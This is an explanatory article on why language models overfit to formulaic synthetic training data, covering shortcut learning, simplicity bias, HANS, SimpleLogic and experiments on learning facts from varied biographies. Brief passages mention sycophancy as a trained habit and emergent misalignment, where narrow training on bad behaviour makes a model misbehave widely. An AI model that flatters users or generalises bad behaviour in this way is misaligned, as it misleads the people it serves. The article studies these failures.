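# Overfitting to formulaic synthetic data: why models learn the template and when variety helps

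## What is formulaic synthetic data, and what does overfitting to it mean?

Synthetic data are training examples that a program or model generates, as opposed to text that people wrote. Developers use very large amounts of them to teach language models facts, skills such as arithmetic, and behaviors such as not flattering the user. The data are formulaic when the examples share features unrelated to the lesson, such as the same opening sentence, the same layout, or the same plot with the names changed. These shared features are the surface pattern, and the fact, rule or skill that the developers mean to teach is the structure. A model overfits to formulaic data when it learns the surface pattern instead of the structure, or learns the structure only where the pattern is present. It then does well on similar examples but may fail when a real user phrases the request differently.

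### How models learn from examples

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its training set is the collection of examples it learns from, and the training loss measures how badly it predicts them. For an example of T tokens the usual loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

A token the model gave a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The same formula applies to every token, whether it is part of what the example is meant to teach or part of the template.

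A model is trained mostly on huge quantities of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on examples of the desired output, typically a user's request and a good reply. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL doesn't need ready-made replies, but it still needs requests, and developers often generate those too.

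To check what a model has learned, developers hold some examples back as a test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice of splitting the data at random, so that the training and test examples come from the same source and are sampled the same way. These test examples are called in-distribution, while examples that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution. For a model trained on synthetic requests, the messages people type into a chat window are nearly always out-of-distribution to some degree.

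### Why developers generate their data

Developers use synthetic data mainly because it costs less. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, recalls that at first only people could write replies good enough to train on. Once GPT-4-class models could too, synthetic data proved far cheaper and easier to revise. Lambert judges that it has largely replaced human-written data for SFT, though leading laboratories still prize human preference judgements. Synthetic datasets have also grown beyond what any team of paid writers produces. Alpaca, an early set from 2023, has 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of worked reasoning, has over a million examples and about 10 billion tokens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also cites competition, since model designs have grown alike and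 data increasingly distinguish one developer's model from another's.

Developers sometimes use synthetic data because the text they want is unavailable. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a design for automatic classifiers, uses mostly synthetic training data because the labelled communications it needed were scarce and partly protected. Generated data also come with answers, since a program that writes an arithmetic problem can compute the solution.

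### Kinds of generator, and what each holds constant

A generator is whatever produces the data. The simplest is a template, a fixed sentence or document pattern with slots for changing values. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used a template to train models out of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. In the template, a user gives a name and an age, says they are a linguistics professor with a doctorate in the field, agrees or disagrees with a claim, and asks whether the assistant agrees. The claims came from 17 public datasets, and the researchers drew on a pool of 100,000 examples. The names, ages, universities and claims vary, but every user is a professor of linguistics, every question offers the same two options, and the user's opinion always comes just before the question.

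The training worked at least in part, and evidently taught the models something beyond the fixed template. The larger models became almost perfect at rejecting obviously wrong sums that the user endorsed, a topic absent from the generated data. However, those test prompts also begin with the user's name, a professorship and a statement of agreement, so on their own they show only that the training transfers to a new subject in a familiar format. Survey questions on politics, philosophy and language research, which have no correct answer, provide better evidence. On these, the models matched the user's view between 4.7% and 10.0% less often than before.

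Procedural generators are programs that build a fresh problem each time. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open library of the same name for RL, with more than 100 generators covering algebra, logic, graphs and games. Some parameters set the difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph, while others change the problem's structure or only its presentation, such as variable names and framing. This gives much more variety than a template that only changes a name, but the problems still follow the programmer's idea of the task. Every problem has an answer that a program can check, and the generator poses questions only in ways that someone has coded.

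The third kind of generator is a language model given the same prompt many times. It can repeat itself, although it looks the least formulaic because no sentence is fixed in advance. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked a model for five exam questions, cleared the conversation, and repeated the request 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. (They counted two items as near-duplicates when numerical representations of their meaning were more than 0.85 similar, on a scale where 1 is identical.) The model has no record of what it wrote in earlier calls, so it returns to its most likely ideas. The rate depends heavily on the subject, and was only about 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

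The repetition can be word for word. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) lists the most common requests among 10,000 that a model wrote without being assigned a persona. One request for a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice* appears 267 times. Three close variants appear 258, 114 and 105 times, so these four requests make up more than 7% of the set.

In fiction, the constant element is often the characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories from 20 models and found that, when no names were specified, the average model gave a single name to about a fifth of its characters. Elara and Elias were among the most common names. This repetition is not explained only by what is common in the training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined OLMo 3, a model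 with open training data, and found that the characteristic words of its lighthouse stories appeared in only 3.8% of the stories used in the later stages of training, but that those few stories had a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

Labs now add further steps to the generation process. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to invent a scenario for each item on a list of good traits, turn it into a user's request, criticise the request for realism, draft a reply and rewrite it. Filters removed poor examples and requests that were too similar. Even so, more than a fifth of the examples in one dataset shared a habit, such as opening with sympathy for the user's feelings. The pattern was visible only across the whole set, because each reply was reasonable by itself.

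### Twenty templates, ten thousand examples

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to recognise requests for someone's date of birth and pick out the name to look up. The developer writes 20 templates, such as "When was [name] born?" and "Give me [name]'s birthday", and fills each with the same 500 names. This produces 10,000 distinct examples but only 20 phrasings.

If these examples are split at random into 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, about 450 of each template's 500 examples land in the training set and 50 in the test set. The chance that all of a given template's examples land in the test set is below one in 10^500. Each name occurs 20 times, and the chance that all 20 occurrences land in the test set is about one in 10^20. The test set therefore almost certainly contains no new templates or names, only new pairings of those that appear in training.

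A model could score 100% on this test by matching each request to one of 20 stored templates and copying whatever fills the gap. A model that understood requests for birthdays in general would get the same score, so the test cannot distinguish the two. It also does not measure how either model would handle a twenty-first phrasing, such as "How old does Maria Lopez turn this year?" Adding more names would not help, because they would appear in the same 20 phrasings. The developer has to hold back whole templates from training instead, as *Narrow Decision Models* does by ensuring that its partitions share no items or paraphrases.

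*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) describes a real frame-matching model. The system turns English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, using only two steps. It chooses a template from the training set, then decides which words of the question go in the slots. By design, it fails completely on a test made up of new queries. It is useful as a baseline because its score on any other test shows how well a model can do there without generalising beyond known templates.

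Linjordet and Balog (2020), in *Sanitizing Synthetic Training Data Generation for Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, measured the effect on a real dataset of 894,499 questions, each paired with a formal query to a database of facts. The dataset's makers had derived its templates from at most about 5,500 seed questions, so the average template accounts for 160 examples or more. Earlier work had split the examples randomly between training and testing. Linjordet and Balog instead tested on templates left out of training, and separately on unseen examples from templates used in training. They trained three small translation networks and scored the output with BLEU, which measures its overlap with the correct query on a scale from 0 to 100. The two better networks scored about 85 on familiar templates and about 54 on new ones. The weakest fell from 65 to 41.

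BLEU gives credit for matching fragments, and formal queries share a lot of standard syntax, so a score of 54 does not mean that half the queries were right. The models tested were also recurrent networks, a design that language models have since moved away from, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how a current model would do. But the flaw in the random split follows from counting, so it applies to any model.

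Overfitting to synthetic data can happen without templates. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) used statistical models fitted to real records as generators. When the training and test data came from the same generator, test scores overstated performance on real data because both datasets contained the generator's mistakes.

### Memorising examples and fitting a narrow generator

People use the word "overfitting" for two different failures. In the first, a model memorises individual examples. It may answer correctly about Maria Lopez in the seventh template because it saw that sentence in training, then answer wrongly when the name changes to Ivan Petrov. In the second, a model handles every name in every template, including pairings it never saw, but still makes mistakes with users because the generator covers too little of what users say. Overfitting to formulaic synthetic data is the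 second failure.

A little bookkeeping shows why the difference matters. Write $L_{\text{train}}$ for the average loss on the training examples, $L_{\text{gen}}$ for the average loss on fresh examples from the same generator, and $L_{\text{user}}$ for the average loss on what real users ask. Then

$$L_{\text{user}} - L_{\text{train}} = (L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{train}}) + (L_{\text{user}} - L_{\text{gen}})$$

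The difference $L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{train}}$ is the extra loss due to memorisation. It can be measured with a random test set, and it normally shrinks with more examples from the generator. The difference $L_{\text{user}} - L_{\text{gen}}$ is the extra loss due to narrowness, which a random test set cannot detect and which can persist however many examples the generator supplies. More examples can still help. Linjordet and Balog's two better networks improved on new templates as they received more examples from the old ones, but a wide gap remained.

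Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" for rules that work on the training data but fail on in-distribution tests. They call a rule a shortcut if it passes in-distribution tests but fails out of distribution. To illustrate a shortcut, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, so it had not just memorised its training pictures. When the positions no longer followed the pattern, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fitted all the training pictures, and the network learned the one that was easier for it.

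Stojanovski and colleagues say that *Reasoning Gym* removes concerns about memorisation, since no two of its problems are identical. But a model could still learn the patterns of the program that generates the problems instead of learning to reason, as *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) shows. BERT, an early language model, was trained on logic problems from one program and was almost perfect on new problems from that program. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the same kind of problems from another program. Training on problems from both programs made it nearly perfect on both, but its accuracy dropped again when the researchers adjusted one program to produce problems with more alternative proofs.

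Training on procedurally generated problems does not always lead to this overfitting. After RL on *Reasoning Gym*'s mathematical problems, a small Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems that the library did not generate. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it gained half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

Much larger models show narrow fitting too. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude's training data are not public, so the cause is hard to establish, but the researchers could trace a similar error in Tülu 3, whose training data are public. About 250 of its training examples ask when a person invented something they did not invent, and the correct reply is to deny that they invented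 it. After training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. A model can answer those training examples correctly either by rejecting false premises or by rejecting all questions of this form.

Model collapse is a different problem, in which models get worse as they train repeatedly on models' own outputs. Rare facts and styles disappear, and errors build up with each round. Overfitting to a narrow generator can happen in a single round of training, even if a person wrote every template by hand.

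## Why does training settle on surface patterns?

Training lowers the loss, which depends only on a model's outputs for the training examples. Two rules that give the same outputs on all those examples have the same loss, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. With formulaic data, a rule that uses the surface pattern often matches the intended rule in this way, because the generator produces the pattern and the right answer together.

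A network can classify the star-and-moon pictures described earlier equally well by position, by shape or, as Geirhos and colleagues note, by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Which rule it learns depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. The network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method all contribute to this bias. The network that learned position was fully connected, so it had separate weights for every pixel location. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, so it could not have taken that shortcut. A language model's architecture offers no comparable protection against templates, since the model processes every word of the template along with the content.

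### What a network learns first

Standard training methods tend to find simple rules, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, treat a feature as simpler when the boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces. In one of their synthetic datasets, each example has 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number separates the two classes. Each of the other 49 also identifies the class with certainty, but the classes alternate across five bands, so a rule based on any one of these numbers needs four cut-offs.

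The trained networks used only the first number. When the researchers shuffled it among the examples, so that it no longer matched the class, the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference. The networks could learn five-band features quickly when nothing simpler was available, so difficulty alone does not explain why they ignored them. Networks also used the digit and ignored the vehicle when trained on images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks.

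They then made the simple number less reliable, so that a rule based on it could reach at most 95% accuracy. The networks still relied only on that number, although any of the other features would have allowed 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore lead a network to a rule that is less accurate even on the training distribution, as well as break ties between equally accurate rules.

Training settles on surface patterns partly because a feature learned early reduces what the network can learn from the examples that contain it. When there are two possible answers and the model gives probability $q$ to the right one, the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters to lower the loss, has size $1-q$ with respect to the model's score. An undecided model has $q = 0.5$ and a gradient of 0.5. If a surface cue has already raised $q$ to 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, fifty times smaller,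 so the example does much less to teach the model the underlying structure.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in the case where common features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features of different strength. It proves that, in a simplified, very wide network with two interacting features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In an accompanying experiment with points on a plane, the network used both axes to separate two classes that overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis. When a small shift removed the overlap, it used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore its use of the vertical axis.

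LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a related result for a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input usually matches the label. Neither of the first two inputs predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn them jointly, while the third is useful immediately. The network learns the third input first, and its weight on that input grows exponentially. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and to 0% on examples where it doesn't. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the third input. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the researchers have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns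 the true rule as well, though it never stops using the third input.

### How much a counterexample teaches

Suppose a dataset asks for yes-or-no answers, both equally common, and a cue gives the right one in a fraction $p$ of examples. A model that uses only the cue does best by giving the cue's answer a probability of $p$. Its average loss is then the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

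measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Without the cue, the model could only guess, at a loss of 0.693. A cue that is right 90% of the time brings the loss down to 0.325, and one that is right 99% of the time brings it down to 0.056. At $p = 1$ the loss is zero, and the structure has nothing left to contribute.

A very small model shows what happens to the gradient. Let its score be $z = as + bc$, where $s$ is the cue's answer and $c$ the structure's answer, each written as +1 or −1, and the weights $a$ and $b$ start at zero. The pull on $b$ is the average of $1-q$ over the dataset, which is 0.5 at the start. Now suppose the model learns the cue first, so that $a$ reaches its best value while $b$ is still zero. Examples that agree with the cue then have $1-q = 1-p$, and counterexamples have $1-q = p$. The pull on $b$ is

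$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

| Share of examples where the cue is right | Best loss from the cue alone (nats) | Remaining pull towards the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the surface pattern and the structure agree on 99% of examples, the pull towards the structure is about 25 times weaker than at the start of training. The structure is easier to learn here than it may be for a real network, because the model already receives the structure's answer as an input and only needs to put weight on it. A real network may have to build that feature first. It can also remove the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions. A set of 10,000 examples has only 100 of them, and a large model can memorise these if it sees them repeatedly.

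Cues this reliable occur in ordinary datasets. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched film reviews for phrases that predict whether the review is favourable. Low scores such as "3/10" appeared in 429 training reviews, and 96.8% of those were negative. High scores and similar phrases appeared in 486, and 98.8% of those were positive. People wrote these reviews freely, whereas a template that always puts the same phrase beside the same answer has a $p$ of exactly 1.

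A network can learn the true rule even when a surface cue predicts the label almost as well, if training goes on for long enough. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on an endless supply of fresh examples. In some of the experiments, the label was the parity of a group of binary inputs (whether an odd or even number were switched on), and the cue was the parity of a smaller group. The cue's reliability made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the networks took far longer to learn the true rule. Even when the cue matched the label 99% of the time, they eventually learned the rule perfectly. On datasets of limited size, though, the slower learning led to worse results. Fine-tuning on a fixed synthetic dataset is more like this second case.

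A strong surface cue can even help a model learn the true rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the cue matched the answer in 90% of training examples, two-layer models with two attention heads learned the true rule in 23 of 30 runs. When it matched in only half, and so was useless, none of them did. One-layer models with a single head showed the opposite pattern, learning the rule in 10 of 30 runs with the useless cue and in none with the strong one.

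Chou and Hoang argue that the model quickly learns the examples that follow the cue, so the counterexamples come to dominate the gradient. At 90% agreement, they measured a gradient 9 to 17 times as large from the counterexamples as from the other examples. The small model above gives the lower figure, since each counterexample pulls with strength 0.9 and each agreeing example with strength 0.1. The evidence for the rest of their explanation is correlational. The dataset contained more than 1,600 counterexamples, so the finding is no reason to expect the same from templates that never vary.

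### Data that support "always Y"

Suppose a developer wants a model to do Y when condition X holds, and generates thousands of examples in which X holds and the reply does Y. A model that always does Y fits these examples perfectly, so learning to check for X would not improve the fit. Rewording the requests does not help, because X still holds in every example.

Tülu 3's false denial about Franklin, described earlier, appears to have arisen this way. Similarly, a model trained only on requests that need clarification can learn to ask for it even when a request is clear.

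The remedy is to add cases where X is absent and Y is wrong. If these make up a fraction $b$ of the data, a model that ignores X has a loss of at least the binary entropy $H(b)$, which is 0.056 nats at 1%, about 0.2 at 5% and 0.693 at 50%. The added cases need to match the others in everything except X. If they are shorter or come from a different template, the model can tell them apart by length or layout without checking for X.

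An uneven mix of answers has a similar but milder effect. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examines COCONUT, a method for training language models to reason in numerical vectors instead of words. The researchers trained one model on multiple-choice exam questions altered so that option C was correct 75% of the time. When this model made a mistake, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions. Its validation accuracy fell only slightly, so the bias was hard to detect from accuracy alone.

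### HANS: inferring meaning from shared words

The best-known early demonstration of shortcuts in language models comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answered "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That rule gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the first is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

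The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 examples. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. That split has an entropy of 0.34 nats, but these examples are so rare that it adds only about 0.002 nats to the average loss over the full set. In about half of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about the word "not".

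The researchers built a test set called HANS to separate the shortcut from real inference. It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of the rule, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it. Each version has five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it does not, with 1,000 examples per template. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored at least 95% where the rule was right, but 16%, 4% and 16% on the three groups where it was wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. People recruited online scored 75% and 77% on the two kinds of example.

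Earlier work had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on sentence pairs that only swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge but had not learned from MNLI to apply it to inference. When they retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of MNLI, its score on HANS rose to 100%.

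That result may just mean that BERT had learned the templates, so the researchers also left some templates out of the extra training. BERT's score on one omitted group rose from 25% to 97%. But when they left out the passive sentences where the right answer was "yes", its score on them fell from 100% to 0%. The extra data still included passive sentences where the answer was "no", so BERT had probably learned a new rule that passives always mean "no".

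### SimpleLogic: shortcuts without varied wording

The people who wrote the MNLI examples might have avoided shortcuts by writing more carefully, but *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* shows that some shortcuts come from the task itself. Each of its logic problems, called SimpleLogic, lists facts such as "Alice is happy" and rules for deriving new facts, and the model must decide whether another fact follows. Every problem uses the same sentence patterns, so the model can't guess the answer from the wording. One generator picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answers, while a second assigns the answers first and then picks facts and rules that fit them.

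The researchers showed that BERT has enough capacity by setting its parameters by hand so that it solved every problem that needed up to ten steps of reasoning. Training did not find such a solution. When BERT trained on the first generator's problems, its accuracy dropped on the second's, as mentioned earlier, and the drop was largest for six-step problems, from 95.5% to 57.3%.

One shortcut was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more facts provable but never fewer, so the answer is more often "true" in problems with more rules. In the first generator's data, about half the answers were "true" for problems with 38 rules, and 92.7% were for problems with 80. The researchers removed this cue for most of the data by generating ten times as many problems and keeping a balanced selection. Accuracy on the second generator's six-step problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the cue accounted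 for only part of the failure.

Removing several cues at once is much harder than removing one, because they are more predictive in combination. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of answers were "true". The share was 97.5% among those whose average rule length also fell in a narrow range, and 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. Balancing these three groups would take at least 5.5, 20 and 55.6 times as much generated data. In the last group, by the entropy formula, a model that used only the three cues would have a loss of just 0.05 nats or so. BERT had to answer without writing out any steps, so its scores are a poor guide to current models that reason in text. But combined cues are a problem for any generator whose problems have measurable properties.

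### Larger models and the head start from pretraining

Larger models avoid some of these errors. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on HANS without training them further. On the word-overlap pairs where the answer was "no", GPT-4 scored 100%, compared with BERT's 16%. It scored only 73.5% on the "no" pairs where the second sentence was an unbroken stretch of the first. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 6% on that group, and asking it to reason step by step raised this to 56.8%. But its score on the matching "yes" pairs fell from 99.7% to 52.5%, so much of the apparent improvement came from answering "yes" less often.

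Fine-tuning can still give a capable model new shortcuts. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three instruction-following models on four classification tasks. They then broke each change in the weights into components and discarded the weaker ones. On a dataset of online comments, this cut the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to five times and lowered overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. The shortcut and the task therefore seem to be partly separable in the weight changes, though the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

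The shortcut may also be a broad trait that is hard to see in any single example. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit also moved rightward on unrelated political topics. Blocking the model from relying more on the unwanted trait cut this drift by more than half and improved the financial advice. Training on a narrow set of bad behaviour can also make a model misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. The paper explains this as the same kind of error, in which the model learns a general trait that happens to accompany the task. A larger model may not solve the problem. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text cause confident factual errors that persist in larger models.

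The small-network results may not apply to language models, because those networks were trained from scratch. A pretrained model already represents grammar, facts and many skills, so it may find the structure as easy to use as the surface pattern and need less variety to learn which one matters. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence for this. Larger versions of the same model lost less accuracy outside the training distribution. RoBERTa, a model of about the same size as BERT but with different pretraining, scored around 20% higher on HANS. The sycophancy training described earlier also transferred to incorrect sums despite its fixed template.

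Pretraining can make the structure as available as the cue. In the two-weight model, if the two are equally available and always agree, $a$ and $b$ receive the same gradient and stay equal. When the cue and the structure later disagree, the score is zero, so the model is right half the time instead of always wrong. Only counterexamples can determine which feature it should follow, but training on them has to change less than in a network that must build the structure from scratch. This fits BERT's rapid improvement on HANS.

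Pretraining also makes many surface patterns easy to use. A language model already represents tone, political leaning and the style of a textbook exercise, so when it trains on a narrow dataset, it can learn to rely on any of these as easily as on the intended structure. Pretraining therefore reduces the need for variety only when the model can use that structure more easily than the surface patterns that appear with it. We cannot infer from this how many counterexamples a given lesson needs, a question that McCoy and colleagues also left open.

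## How many wordings does a model need to learn a fact apart from its wording?

Facts are convenient for testing how much variety a lesson needs, because researchers can invent a fact, control every sentence that mentions it, and then ask for it in a way the model has not seen. In the best-known experiment, five varied texts about each person were almost enough for the model to learn the facts apart from their wording. But the number needed depends on what differs between the texts, how long training lasts, and what else the model has learned.

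### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six details: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, with one sentence per detail, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates for that detail. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." In the basic dataset, each person has a single biography, and the details always come in the same order.

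They trained a small language model from scratch on the biographies alone, until it predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half the people, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. So the model had seen the biography of everyone in the test and the wording of every question, but no questions about those people.

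The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of its correct answers were dates of birth, which came directly after the name and which it got right 33% of the time. A model over five times as large that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed with every fine-tuning setting tried.

Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies per person | Test questions answered correctly |
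|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences, each in a random order | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each in a random order | 96.6% |

All these models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with five biographies per person saw each one about a fifth as often. The improvement therefore came from the differences between the texts rather than from more training.

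Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. A model trained on five paraphrases in the standard order still answered most questions wrong, while one trained on five shuffled copies of the same sentences answered 70% correctly. Shuffling each person's sentences only once did not help, because the model still saw that person's details in only one order.

### What the model links to the name

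To find out where the model had stored the details, Allen-Zhu and Li froze it and trained a simple classifier to read each detail from the model's internal state at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier did little better than guessing the employer until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right before any details had appeared, when the model had read little more than the person's name.

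The fixed biographies offer a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section. There are 67,200 possible dates of birth and 200 birth cities, which gives about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so a date and a city together identify one person more than 99% of the time. A model can predict that someone born in Princeton on a particular date works at Meta without linking the employer to the name, and its loss will be just as low. The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains neither the date nor the city, so a model that relies on this shortcut can't answer it.

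This also explains why order matters so much. Paraphrasing changes the words around the date and the city, but both still come before the employer. Shuffling changes which details come first, so only the name always comes before the employer. When the researchers shuffled the sentences in pairs, with the university always before the field of study, the classifier predicted the field of study much better once the university had appeared. Shuffling weakened only the links between details whose order it changed.

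In another test, they gave the model just a name and tried to read the person's details from its internal state. The results closely matched the model's accuracy on questions. They concluded that fine-tuning on questions can retrieve a detail only if earlier training has linked it to the name.

### Questions and well-covered people

The model did much better when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into its training from the start. It still saw one fixed biography per person and questions about only half the people, but it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. It answered 77.7% correctly when the biographies were more natural ones written by Llama, an open language model.

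Unusually, the model first learned the answers for people whose questions it saw, which helped it predict the same details in their biographies. Much later, it learned to answer questions about the other people. A question gives no details about a person except the name, so the model has to link the answer to the name. It then apparently stored other people's details in the same way. Questions made up 80% of the training tokens, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and accuracy fell when their share was lower.

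Varied texts about some people can also help a model answer questions about others. The researchers added 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original people had one biography each, in a random order. Accuracy on questions about them rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the fine-tuning questions were only about the celebrities. Adding books and Wikipedia articles instead did not have this effect, and the benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats. A model may therefore need only one wording of a fact if it sees enough similar facts in several wordings.

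### The order in which a model learns facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model through training on similar biographies. They used 25 templates for each detail and set aside five of them per person for testing. Each time a person came up in training, a program assembled a new biography with the details in random order. A model therefore could not do well on the test by memorising whole texts.

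The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned how common each answer was, without linking answers to people. For a field of study, with 100 equally likely options, a model at this stage has a loss of $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. Its performance then stopped improving for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports similar stages in a more abstract setup.

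During the plateau, the model seems to be learning which earlier tokens to draw information from, which transformers do through attention. Early in training, the model's attention to the person's name was weak when it predicted a detail, and it grew throughout the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training using attention patterns from a model that had passed the plateau, the new model skipped it. Until the model attends to the name when predicting a detail, its errors do little to correct what it has stored about that person.

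Random sentence order was crucial in these experiments too, and the model needed some variety in wording. It learned more in total when it trained on a small group of people first and everyone later. The small group shortened the plateau, and the full set prevented the model from overfitting to a few people. This schedule changes the number of people, not the number of wordings, but wording has a similar trade-off between early speed and later generalisation.

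### A hundred facts in ten templates

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, measured that trade-off in a small, fully controlled setup. Each of their 100 facts is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, like a country and its capital but without the meaning. Each of their 10 templates produces a 50-token sequence, with one place for the source in the first half and one for the target in the second. The other positions hold filler drawn from three other tokens. In each template, the probability of the next filler token depends on the one before it.

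The diversity level is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At a level of 0.1, each fact appears in one of the ten templates, and at 0.9 it appears in nine. Every fact and every template appears about equally often at all levels. Only the pairings change, so the comparison separates the effect of diversity from that of the amount of training.

After training a transformer with four layers, the researchers gave it the first half of a sequence, including the source, and had it write the second half. They used three measures:

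- Factual accuracy is the share of completions that contain the correct target and no other fact token.
- Position accuracy measures whether the model puts a fact token in the reserved place and filler everywhere else.
- Statistical loss measures how far the model's probabilities for the filler differ from the template's true probabilities.

They calculated each measure for pairings of fact and template that were in the training data and for pairings that were not. They also compared three template structures, in which the templates differed in the positions of the source and target, in the statistics of the filler, or in both.

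Every model eventually became perfect on the pairings it had seen. On unseen pairings, the effect of low diversity depended on the structure:

| What differs between templates | Factual accuracy | Position accuracy | Statistical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Fails severely | Improves slowly or fails | Little affected |
| Filler statistics | Slightly delayed | Little affected | Rises with long training |
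| Both | Fails | Improves slowly or fails | Rises with long training |

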